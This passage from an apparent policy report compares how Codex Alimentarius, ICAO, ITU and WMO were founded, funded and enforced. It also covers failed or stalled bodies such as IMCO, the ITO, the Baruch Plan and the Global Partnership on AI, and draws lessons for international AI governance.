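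The programme ran short of money almost at once. FAO had asked interested governments to pay into a trust fund, but few paid enough. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Finance of the Joint FAO/WHO Food Standards Programme* gives an "austerity" budget of $108,300 for 1964 and a possible deficit of $50,000. France paid nothing into the fund. The US State Department also refused to contribute, so the American food industry paid for the country's early participation, according to Rosman's *Public Participation in International Pesticide Regulation* (1993). FAO and WHO moved the programme into their regular budgets in 1974, with FAO paying three-quarters. Apart from extra money from FAO, the budget then stayed flat in real terms for almost two decades.

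### Health and trade

Codex aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair trade. One rule can often serve both aims, but they favour different kinds of expertise, and in the 1960s they led to a quarrel over hygiene. *The Emergence of International Food Safety Standards and Guidelines* (Ramsingh, 2014) reconstructs that quarrel from the archives.

The Codex hygiene committee described the whole process of making a food, including the layout of the plant and the habits of its workers, but for the finished product it asked only for such things as freedom from "objectionable matter". WHO called specifications of this kind "not scientifically correct" and set up its own expert group on hygiene. It wanted limits on bacteria, which inspectors would check by testing a statistical sample. The dairy federation also objected to the committee's approach, because governments would struggle to write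 codes of behaviour into law. Codex eventually kept both approaches, with separate codes of practice and end-product standards. Both are useful. End-product standards, for example, let an importing country test a shipment for bacteria when it cannot observe the workers' hygiene.

David Kay, whose 1976 study Rosman cites, found that the pesticide committee worked mainly to ease trade and assumed that health would be protected. Delegates talked mostly about their own national limits and how proposed limits would affect their exports.

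### Eight steps to a standard

Kay counted ten steps in the procedure, and the later version has eight. The example is a limit on a fungicide in grapes.

| Step | What happens | The fungicide limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission approves the work and gives it to a committee | A working group of the pesticide committee puts the fungicide on its priority list |
| 2 | The secretariat obtains a proposed draft | Independent experts study the data and suggest a limit |
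| 3 | Governments and international organisations comment | Wine-exporting countries say whether their growers can meet it |
| 4 | The committee reviews the comments | It keeps the limit, changes it or asks the experts to look again |
| 5 | The Commission considers the text | It adopts the limit as a draft standard |
| 6 | Governments and organisations comment again | They can raise new data or effects on their trade |
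| 7 | The committee reviews the new comments | It settles the final figure |
| 8 | The Commission adopts the standard | The limit enters the Codex |

The Commission seeks consensus and can send a text back, so a standard may take years. In 1991, for example, it decided to turn its regional standards into worldwide ones, including the European standard for natural mineral waters. Two years later, the mineral water standard was still at Step 3, and Brazil said it could not accept many of the provisions.

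A Codex text could matter while it was still a draft. When the United States seized the wine, Codex had only a draft limit for the fungicide procymidone. The manufacturer asked American regulators to base their own limit on the draft, and the regulators considered it when they set an interim limit in 1991.

### Experts who advise and governments that decide

The Codex Alimentarius Commission separated scientific advice from decisions at its first session, according to the session's report, *Allocation of Preparatory Work on Draft Standards*. The joint expert committee on additives would judge safety and set maximum daily intakes. A Codex committee of government delegates, which the Netherlands agreed to host, would then decide how much of each additive to allow in each food. The Commission divided the work on pesticides in the same way. FAO and WHO appoint the pesticide experts as individuals,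 and the experts' advice does not bind the delegates.

Invented figures can show how experts use scientific evidence to set a pesticide limit. Suppose test animals show no effect from a fungicide at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The experts divide this by a safety factor of 100, so an adult weighing 60 kg could safely eat 6 mg a day for life. They base the limit for grapes on how much residue careful growers leave. If that is up to 4 mg per kilogram of grapes, they might propose a limit of 5 mg. Someone who eats 300 g of grapes at that limit takes in 1.5 mg, a quarter of the safe daily amount.

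The weakness is that the same person may eat the fungicide in other foods. Austria complained in 1993 that nothing directly linked the limits to the safe daily intake. GAO calculated that Americans eating food with the highest permitted residues of the weedkiller diquat would take in 31% of the safe amount under American limits and 94% under Codex limits. For the insecticide malathion, intake would have been lower under Codex limits.

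The separation was also less strict in practice than on paper. In a review for the 1993 session, the consultant Steve Hathaway found that the additives experts sometimes made policy decisions, such as whether there was a good reason to use a substance. The choice of scientific method can also involve policy. American regulators assumed that a pesticide that causes cancer carries some risk at any dose, whereas the Codex experts looked for a dose below which they saw no effect. Because Codex could not require companies to submit data, the experts had to work with what they received.

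### Few governments accepted the standards

After Step 8, each government could notify Codex that it accepted the standard in full or with specified deviations, or it could do nothing. The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted these rules in 1965.

By 1994 Codex had 146 members, 237 food standards and 3,274 pesticide limits, according to FAO. But the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1993) reported that only about 10% of members, or roughly 14 countries, had notified any acceptance of pesticide limits under its revised procedure. Some delegations said they could not accept limits that ignored environmental concerns. The European Community was still working out how it would accept Codex standards.

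The notifications probably understate how much countries used the texts, since a government could copy a standard without reporting it. Still, countries had little incentive to accept the standards. A telegraph office that ignored the common code lost its own traffic, but a country that ignored a Codex standard could still import food, and foreign exporters bore most of the cost of meeting its separate rule. Ignoring the standard also left the government free to set a stricter limit or protect its own farmers. Exporting countries wanted others to accept the standards but could not make them do so.

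In 1993 the Commission tried a milder form of acceptance called "free distribution", under which a country would let in food that met the Codex standard but would not have to ban food that did not meet it. The Commission particularly urged rich importing countries to use this option.

### Companies in the room

Industry took part from the beginning. At the first session, the Commission let the international federation of margarine associations draft the margarine standard, and fruit juice producers supplied drafts for juices. Companies could also join national delegations as advisers, and their federations could attend as observers.

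Critics began counting the participants in Codex meetings when trade negotiators proposed giving Codex standards legal weight. Avery (1993), in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*, reports figures from *Cracking the Codex*, a study for Britain's National Food Alliance of the committees that met between 1989 and 1991. Industry supplied 26% of all participants and 81% of the non-governmental members of national delegations, while public interest groups supplied 1% of those members. The food company Nestlé sent 30 experts, and only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more. Rosman reports that 124 government officials, 64 people from agrochemical and food companies and two consumer representatives attended one pesticide meeting in April 1991. Rosman's numbers come from Tim Lang, who co-wrote *Cracking the Codex*, so they do not independently support its findings.

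Those who replied did not dispute the counts. Nestlé said that only governments could be members, and that it was logical for them to ask the largest food company for help. A pesticide makers' association pointed out that industry provided almost all the data used to set the limits. Marvin Norcross, an American delegate, said that many scientists were on delegations for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". The British government told Parliament that officials led its delegations and that industry and consumer groups came as advisers (Hansard, 1991).

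GAO's comparison of the limits themselves is a better test of industry's influence than attendance. Of 1,267 comparable limits, the Codex limit was stricter in 34% and the American one in 19%, which is hard to reconcile with simple capture by industry. But for pesticides that US regulators considered probable carcinogens, the American limit was stricter in 55% of cases and the Codex limit in 27%. The American safe daily intake was also lower for 66% of the 78 pesticides compared. Officials warned GAO that such differences did not prove either system more protective, partly because the two measured residues differently. The critics' strongest argument is that regulators depended on data from the companies they were regulating.

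The consumer unions' international federation told the Commission's 1993 session that its member groups lacked the money to attend. Many delegations opposed industry funding for the groups because they thought it would compromise the groups' independence. The Commission also refused the federation an observer's seat on its executive committee and left it to governments to involve consumers at home.

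### The seven conditions, at the founding and 30 years later

| Founding condition | 1961–63 | By 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Moderate: joining cost little, but exporters gained only if importers accepted the standards | Much the same |
| Leading powers inside | Yes: the United States and the main western European countries | Yes, in a nearly universal body |
| Narrow mandate | Yes, but with two aims that could conflict | Under strain, as trade negotiators took an interest |
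| Earlier practice | Very strong: the dairy, European and fruit and vegetable standards | Three decades of its own work |
| Agreed measures | Partly: joint experts on additives, but few common laboratory methods | Better, though national regulators still measured residues differently |
| Industry backing | Strong, with a defined place | Strong, and controversial |
| Outside enforcement | None | None until the trade agreement of 1995 |

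Codex met most of the conditions at least in part and clearly lacked only outside enforcement, so it is useful evidence on that condition. It produced thousands of texts, but few governments formally accepted them. Earlier practice and industry backing seem to have been enough to get standards written, but they did not persuade importing countries to give up their own rules.

Agreed ways of measuring came partly out of the Commission's work, as they had for the weather services. In 1963 the Commission put off grade standards for wheat because countries first needed more uniform ways of sampling and analysing it. It also asked for laboratory methods that several laboratories had tested extensively and that ordinary laboratories could use.

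Keohane's argument about predecessors fits the founding of Codex better than the founding of ICAO. The American government would not pay and France did not join the fund, but the commission still started, with 18 fruit and vegetable standards and several other drafts that earlier bodies had written.

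## How well the four have governed since

For more than 40 years after ICAO's founding, hardly anyone outside a country checked whether it followed the Standards it had accepted. The US Federal Aviation Administration began checking in August 1991. By September 1993 it had assessed 26 countries and found that 16 did not meet international standards, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*. Some had no inspectors to investigate violations, and some had no rules for punishing an airline.

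The FAA focused on countries whose airlines flew to the United States, so its results don't give a worldwide failure rate. They are still hard to reconcile with one popular explanation of ICAO's success. In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's Standards to the duty to notify ICAO of differences from them. He thinks this built a culture of compliance because states could see what others did. That duty was 44 years old by 1991, yet most of the countries the FAA checked still fell short.

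### Checks by a large market, then by ICAO

The FAA made its checks a formal programme in August 1992. The programme assesses a country's aviation authority, not its individual airlines (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*). *Aviation Safety*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Li, 1994), reports that in the September 1994 results, 17 of 30 countries met the standards, nine failed and four passed with conditions. Airlines from the nine could not fly to the United States unless they leased aircraft and crews from a country with adequate oversight.

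A year earlier only ten countries had met the standards, and the FAA had added only four countries since, so at least three must have gone from failing to passing within a year. Governments that had neglected ICAO's rules for decades could hire inspectors quickly once their airlines stood to lose American routes. The American side also had gaps. The FAA referred 146 violations by foreign airlines to the airlines' governments, and 48 led to no action, mostly because the referrals arrived too close to the legal deadline or after it.

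ICAO's own audits became mandatory in 1999. From 2022 to 2024 its auditors worked from a list of 790 questions and left out those that did not apply. The score is

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts the world average audit score at 68.67% for 159 states at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% in 2014. ICAO gives 69% for 2025. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. For example, a country that built no aircraft might have faced 700 questions, and 480 satisfactory answers would have given it a score of 68.6%.

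The breakdown is more revealing than the average, because some questions test adoption and others compliance.

| What the auditors check | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 34.5% | 61.0% |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% | 34.5% | 48.5% |
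| Fixing the problems found | 55.1% | 57.1% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

In ICAO's audits, West and Central African states now score above the world average on their aviation laws but far below it on fixing the problems their inspectors find. Passing a law is easier than grounding a national airline, and the audits have raised the world average on fixing problems by only two points in ten years.

Scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15 points. ICAO takes these results as a sign that its programme works, but a state that scored unusually badly in one audit will tend to do better in the next anyway. Six states, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit.

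Results became public slowly. By mid-2008 every member had agreed to put its results on a public website, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), but a state could post a one-page chart instead of more detailed findings.

### The European ban list

Europe's list of banned airlines grew out of a series of crashes. In January 2004 an Egyptian charter jet crashed near Sharm el-Sheikh and killed all 148 people on board, most of them Europeans. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) also explains why bans by single countries failed. One airline banned by some EU states flew to the nearest airports in states that still admitted it, and its passengers went on by bus, so the banning states lost traffic to their neighbours. Other countries retaliated against the airlines of states that imposed bans.

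Since March 2006, a ban on an airline has applied across the whole EU. The Commission proposes each ban, based mainly on ICAO's Standards, and a committee of national experts gives an opinion. In June 2026 the list held 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to Euronews (2026). Another 22 on the list held Russian certificates, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

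The EU's ban list has probably improved compliance in some countries. Kazakhstan made air safety a political priority for several years until the EU lifted its ban, and seven countries had come off the list by June 2018. Others had been on it since 2006 without much reform. Kyrgyzstan came off after 20 years, and the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) attributes its removal to better oversight.

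The Commission's numerical evidence is weaker than it looks. European inspectors check foreign aircraft on the ground, and each airline gets a score that rises with the faults they find. The average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. But if nine airlines score 1 and a tenth scores 5, banning the tenth lowers the average from 1.4 to 1 although no airline has improved. According to the evaluation itself, some poor airlines stayed away from Europe to avoid a ban. Its three detailed case studies all covered countries that had got off the list, so they are little help in explaining why others did not.

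Nicholas Sabatini, a former head of safety at the FAA, told Flight Safety Foundation (2009) that he disliked blacklists because "you don't know what the criteria are". The EU publishes the criteria for its blacklist, but one of them is an authority's "willingness" to fix faults, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

### Did any of this make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since 1999. In 2025 airlines had 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures, and only four were fatal. Single years are a poor guide, though. The accident rate rose from 1.87 in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025). Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although there were fewer fatal accidents. One crash, of an Air India jet at Ahmedabad, killed 260 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

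ICAO counts far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than it projects by applying the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999 to today's traffic. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of better engines or cockpit warning systems, and ICAO itself says only that the audits helped together with other factors.

Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fall as compliance with ICAO's standards rises, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline business. A later regression by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), published under the same title, also linked fatalities to compliance, as well as to GDP and population. Airlines that pass the industry's own audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest, according to IATA (2026). Well-run airlines are more likely to seek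 an audit and well-run states are more likely to score highly, so these results could hold even if the audits had no effect on safety.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an audit or a ban. That would take a comparison of similar airlines from states with and without a ban, before and after it began. Zainuddin used this kind of comparison to study the economic effects of the FAA's 2019 downgrade of Malaysia, and Zainuddin (2021) reports that earlier research found such downgrades harmful to a country's aviation sector. That is good evidence that governments have a reason to avoid downgrades, but it doesn't show that downgrades make flying safer. It seems likely that outside checks saved lives, mainly because so many states had no inspectors before, but nobody can say how many lives.

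### Where ICAO has done badly

Climate policy is a harder problem for ICAO than safety. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to work through ICAO on emissions from international flights, and its members took until 2016 to agree on a global scheme. Under the scheme, airlines buy carbon credits for emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. If covered flights emitted 100 units in 2019 and emit 95 now, airlines must offset ten units but can still emit all 95. States could stay out until 2027, and China and India did.

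The EU had tried to force faster action by charging foreign airlines for their emissions under its own carbon market from 2012. China forbade its airlines to take part, the US Congress passed a law that let the government do the same, and the EU limited the charge to flights within Europe. Its safety bans never met this much resistance, because they enforced rules that the airlines' own governments had accepted, and no such rules existed for emissions. Airlines also have more reason to fly safely, which protects their own passengers, than to bear the cost of emission cuts that benefit the whole world.

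ICAO has also handled disputes between states poorly. Its Council can rule on them, but the Council's members are governments with their own alliances, and for 80 years they avoided deciding who was right. In May 2025 the Council ruled on the merits of a case for the first time, finding that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Russia rejected the ruling and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

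### What the WTO did to Codex

The history of Codex is close to a before-and-after test of outside enforcement. Before 1995, few governments had notified that they accepted Codex pesticide limits. That year, the WTO's new food safety agreement made Codex texts a benchmark in trade disputes. The Commission, its committees and its procedures changed little afterwards.

Growth hormones for cattle were the first big test. American farmers used them, the European Community had banned the meat, and the Commission voted against setting limits for them in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the WTO opened, the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then took the EU to the WTO and won. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment, although they held that a country does not have to copy a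 Codex standard. In 1999 the United States put tariffs of 100% on $116.8 million worth of European goods a year, but the EU kept its ban. In the compliance condition, L was too small, because allowing hormone-treated beef would have hurt European governments much more politically.

Codex standards did change European law when less was at stake. EU rules allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while a Codex standard allowed others if the label identified the species. Peru, which exports a different species, won a WTO case in 2002 under a companion agreement on technical rules, and the EU amended its law the next year.

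The vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. The experts who advise Codex had judged low residues safe. Opponents, including the EU, doubted the evidence, which included a study of the drug's effects on the heart in only six volunteers. In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one delegation had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. The EU and China still refused meat from treated animals. Codex adopts most texts without a vote, but it voted again in 2023 over zilpaterol, a similar drug.

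More legal force did bring more politics, since nobody would have lobbied so hard over a text that every government could ignore. But the WTO may not have been the only cause. The 1991 vote came before the agreement took effect, though trade negotiators were already planning to give Codex texts legal weight. Consumers in rich countries were also growing more suspicious of farm drugs at the time.

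The test is also weak on compliance. In 2005 the Commission abolished the procedure by which governments notified their acceptance of standards, because the WTO had made it largely pointless. Those notifications were the best measure of adoption before 1995, and nothing has replaced them, so the two periods can't be compared fairly. Effects on food safety are even harder to compare. The WHO estimated that unsafe food made 600 million people ill in 2010, but no comparable global estimate exists for the years before the WTO agreement. Outside enforcement plainly made governments take Codex more seriously, but it is much less clear that it made food safer.

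### Radio waves and the internet

ITU's record on radio frequencies is good. Governments meet every three or four years to revise the Radio Regulations, and most countries follow them because a station that ignores its neighbours' frequencies is likely to suffer interference itself. The rules work least well against a state that interferes deliberately. In 2024 ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop disrupting satellites that serve several European countries, but ITU cannot penalise states that refuse. Jamming has become so common near war zones that ITU, ICAO and the UN's shipping agency jointly asked states in 2025 to protect satellite navigation.

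ITU did much worse with the internet. From the late 1970s its telephone committee worked with the International Organization for Standardization on Open Systems Interconnection, a family of rules for connecting computers. The telephone administrations backed it, and the American and several European governments told their agencies to buy equipment that followed it. Meanwhile engineers with American defence funding had developed TCP/IP, a simpler set of rules that was free to use and already worked. From 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force developed it further. The task force has no member states, and anyone can join its discussions.

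By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won out over rival standards for connecting computers. Each new user gains by joining the largest network. This had helped ITU with telephones but now worked against it, because the largest computer network used standards ITU had not set. Government mandates could not easily reverse that lead. ITU still has some influence, since browsers check the identity of websites with certificates in a format from an ITU Recommendation.

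Some governments later tried to give ITU a role in the internet by treaty. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, states revised their 1988 rules on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted provisions on security and spam, and the conference attached a resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies feared that this would lead to government control of content. Of the 144 delegations that could sign, 89 did. The 55 that did not included the United States, Britain, Japan and most EU countries. International traffic carried on as before, since operators by then relied mostly on commercial contracts. ITU estimated that six billion people, about three-quarters of humanity, were online in 2025. It can claim some credit for coordinating the radio spectrum their phones use, but much less for the internet itself.

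### Forecasts and free data

Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved steadily by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day one was ten years ago. Most of the gain came from faster computers, satellites and better ways of feeding observations into models, none of which WMO built.

Exchanged data still matter, and forecasters can measure how much by leaving some out. When the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts removed all reports from aircraft, its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height became up to 15% worse. Such experiments measure the value of one kind of data, but not how many countries would keep sharing data if WMO did not exist. The directors' old association suggests that many would.

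WMO's hardest arguments have been about money. By the early 1990s some European weather services had to earn part of their income by selling data and forecasts, and they objected when private firms used free data to undercut them. The United States wanted all data to stay free. In 1995 the WMO congress divided the data into two categories. Members had to share "essential" data free and without restriction, but could put conditions on the commercial re-export of "additional" data.

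Private firms then became suppliers as well as customers, and some now sell observations from their own satellites to governments under licences that may limit sharing. In 2021 WMO replaced the old policy with one that also covers oceans, ice and air quality. Members must exchange "core" data free and without restriction and should exchange "recommended" data. The free archive has also become valuable to AI firms such as Google and Huawei, which trained forecasting models on a European record of past weather that draws heavily on exchanged observations.

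As theory would predict, compliance is weakest among poor countries and small islands. The 2021 congress also set a minimum number of stations and reports for each country, and these places were supplying only a small fraction of theirs. As with the island stations of the 1880s, the owner of a station pays for it, but its reports help everyone. WMO and two other UN bodies have set up a fund to cover the cost. Rich countries can fall short too. In 2025 the US National Weather Service suspended some balloon launches because it lacked staff.

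### Who still belongs, and who pays

In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations (Karsu, 2026, *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*). ICAO, ITU, WMO and FAO were not on the list, although the government was still reviewing its membership of other bodies. The United States has also withdrawn from WHO (JURIST, 2026, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*), one of Codex's two parent organisations. It can remain in Codex through the other, FAO, because a country needs to belong to only one of them.

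Member states do not always pay on time. The United States and China are together responsible for about two-fifths of WMO's regular budget, and in 2025 WMO planned to cut jobs because large members, including the United States, were behind with their payments. ITU relies less on fixed bills because each state chooses how much to contribute, but a state can also choose to contribute less. China, Japan, Russia and the main European states belong to all four bodies, although ICAO's members voted Russia off the Council in 2022 and refused it a seat again in 2025.

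### What this says about the founding conditions

Comparisons within each agency are the most useful because the founding conditions are the same. ICAO has the same members, treaty and staff for safety as for emissions, yet it has done far better on safety. Codex's standard prevailed on sardines but not on hormones, and WMO finds it easier to collect data from existing stations than to get new ones built. Founding conditions cannot explain these differences. The type of problem and the distribution of costs explain them better.

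A body can be founded without much enforcement and acquire it later from outside. The 1944 Chicago Convention gave states the right to refuse substandard aircraft, but the United States did not use it systematically until the 1990s. Codex had existed for 32 years before the WTO provided a trade court that could use its standards. In both cases, outside enforcement was possible because the standards were already written and specific enough to check against. Plans to bar uncertified AI from large markets also depend on having such standards.

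The conditions that let an agency govern well can also lapse. The telegraph administrations that founded ITU ran the networks, so their membership was enough to make it effective. A century later, the people who built the new networks were outside ITU, and it had no power over them.

The agencies' records are less useful for ranking the conditions by importance, because all four agencies survived and their results owe a great deal to technology they did not invent. Evidence that industry backing or a narrow mandate was necessary for survival should come from bodies that lacked one of them and failed.

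## Bodies of the same kind that failed or stalled

All four agencies survived, so any feature they share can look like a reason for their survival. If industry backed eight of ten bodies that survived and eight of ten that failed, its backing would not explain the difference.

The fairest comparisons for ICAO and WMO are bodies that the same governments planned in the same years. Between 1944 and 1948 the United States, Britain and their allies worked on both agencies, as well as a shipping organisation, a trade organisation and an authority for atomic energy. The shipping body took ten years to start, and the other two never did. American enthusiasm for international bodies can't explain these different outcomes, because American officials promoted all five. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, is from a later period, but its subject is the closest to that of a global AI body.

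### A shipping organisation that took ten years

In 1889 a conference in Washington rejected a permanent shipping commission as not "expedient". The delegates did not explain why, but IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* attributes the decision to the shipping industry's suspicion of any attempt to control it.

Governments tried again in early 1948, when 32 delegations met in Geneva. Their convention created the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Like ICAO, IMCO would promote common standards for safety and navigation. But it would also encourage governments to stop discriminating against foreign ships, and it could consider "unfair restrictive practices" by shipping companies. Shipping lines had long formed groups, called conferences, that agreed rates and sailings and limited competition.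 If governments could not settle a complaint about such practices themselves, they could bring it to IMCO.

IMCO could only advise, but even this worried the main shipping states. According to *The Curriculum of Imco* (1960), 21 countries voted for the convention and China voted against it. Seven abstained, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which still opposed the organisation in 1954. Shipowners feared that governments would take over decisions the industry had made itself. Greece ratified in 1950, withdrew its ratification in 1956 and restored it in 1958, warning that it might leave if IMCO took up commercial matters.

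Other governments objected that the convention favoured the few countries that dominated shipping. It reserved 12 of the Council's 16 seats for the nations with the largest interests in shipping or seaborne trade, and Chile considered this undemocratic.

The IMCO convention needed 21 states to join before it could take effect, including seven with at least a million tons of shipping each. It reached that threshold on 17 March 1958, when Egypt and Japan joined. By then so many members had attached declarations or reservations that IMCO could do little except technical work. Several used identical wording and said they might consider withdrawing if IMCO went beyond that.

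The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, another shipping treaty of 1948, covered ship construction, fire protection, lifesaving appliances, radio and dangerous cargoes. It took effect in November 1952, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, more than five years before the IMCO convention. The IMCO convention's economic clauses probably account for much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the safety treaty revised an older one and did not create a new organisation.

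### The trade charter that Congress never voted on

Delegates in Havana finished the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) in the same month as the IMCO convention. In *The International Trade Organization*, Toye traces the plan largely to wartime talks between American and British officials. The ITO would have been a UN specialised agency with rules on tariffs, import quotas, commodity agreements and foreign investment.

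Negotiators added exceptions to the charter as more countries joined the talks. Eighteen countries attended the first session in London in 1946, and 56 went to Havana. Most of the 56 considered themselves economically underdeveloped and wanted to protect new industries with import quotas, and the Americans eventually gave way. For example, the final text required the ITO to approve a quota automatically if the industry had started between 1939 and 1948 and no existing trade agreement covered its products. Britain objected strongly, partly because it had won fewer exceptions.

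Fifty-three countries signed the conference's final act, but the concessions that won their signatures made the charter harder to defend in the United States. Protectionists opposed any international body with a say over American trade. The National Association of Manufacturers, which favoured freer trade, thought this charter would do more harm than good. Investors found its protection of foreign property too weak.

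In May 1948 the American negotiator Clair Wilcox told a private meeting that the charter stopped other countries from doing things they wanted to do, while the United States would give up nothing. He could not make this argument in public because, although it might have persuaded Congress, it would have alienated the other governments that still had to ratify.

Truman (1949) asked Congress in April of that year to authorise US membership of the International Trade Organisation. Other governments waited for the result. *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), a Board of Trade memorandum to the British Cabinet, shows that Britain had put off its own decision for a year for this reason. Congress never voted, and the administration gave up in December 1950. Britain dropped the charter soon afterwards. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), in the New Zealand newspaper The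 Press, commented that the charter "could have no real meaning" without the United States.

Chance also played a part. The charter's main supporters had left the State Department after the Havana conference, and the Korean War took up Congress's time from June 1950. But Toye doubts that a better publicity campaign would have saved the charter.

The narrower General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived. Governments had negotiated it in 1947 as a temporary measure until the ITO began. It covered countries that had handled three-quarters of pre-war world trade, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947). Since 1934 Congress had let presidents negotiate tariff cuts, so the administration could join GATT without a new vote. Members could easily ignore GATT's procedure for settling disputes, whereas the ITO charter provided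 for binding rulings through the International Court of Justice. The weaker agreement governed world trade until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

### International control of atomic energy

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), published by the American government in March 1946, was the most ambitious plan of the period. It proposed an international authority that would carry out the dangerous atomic work itself. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board that wrote it. Acheson's committee agreed with the report that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope, because it would have to watch national programmes restrained only by a promise.

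Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed that the authority own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect all others, and survey the world's uranium and thorium. Its staff would have free access for this work.

Putting the dangerous plants under the authority was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority may run plants that produce fissile material, any other such plant is a violation, and inspectors do not have to work out whether it serves a power station or a bomb, as they would if countries could run their own. This raises p, the chance of being caught, in the compliance condition C < p × L.

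Baruch also wanted to raise L, what a violator would lose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, but Baruch demanded swift penalties that no great power could veto. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

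The two sides disagreed about the order of the steps as well as the penalties.

| Issue | American plan | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A working control system, after which the United States stops making bombs | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Inspection | Access for the authority's own staff | From November 1946, special inspection bodies under the Security Council |
| Punishment | No veto | The veto stays |

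On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, again objected to losing the veto and argued that the plan violated the UN Charter. *The Manhattan Project* adds the complaint that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

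Soviet documents suggest that changing the terms would not have helped. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan in October 1946 as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. Stalin accepted the idea of inspection a few days later, after a scientific adviser warned that opposing it made the Soviet position look weak. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up.

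Even if the Soviet Union had wanted international control, the plan's stages gave it a reason to refuse, because it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. In the racing example, this is close to the worst outcome for a state, which is to restrain itself while the other side races. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough, and they warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case.

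In 1957 governments instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has much less power. It can inspect facilities and report violations to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. By 1957 the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and no government had to give any up to join.

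### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel. At the 2019 G7 summit, every member except the United States supported the idea. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the body and to isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). It also had the body renamed because the original name sounded too much like the climate panel's. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started with 15 members and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

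Its difficulties began with its structure. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members thought the two founders controlled everything. This also made it hard to raise money, because governments can rarely fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The uncertain budget led to frequent staff changes. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

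The members also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Its experts expected to recommend policy, but several governments, including the US government, insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI would produce practical tools to carry it out. The experts became frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert group wrote a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems. In July 2024 the OECD announced that it would merge GPAI into its AI work.

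GPAI recruited well, growing to 29 members in four years, and the merged body has 44. The commentary favors the OECD's way of working, so its verdict on GPAI may be somewhat harsh. Still, a member that ignored GPAI lost almost nothing, because GPAI had no common rules or shared data.

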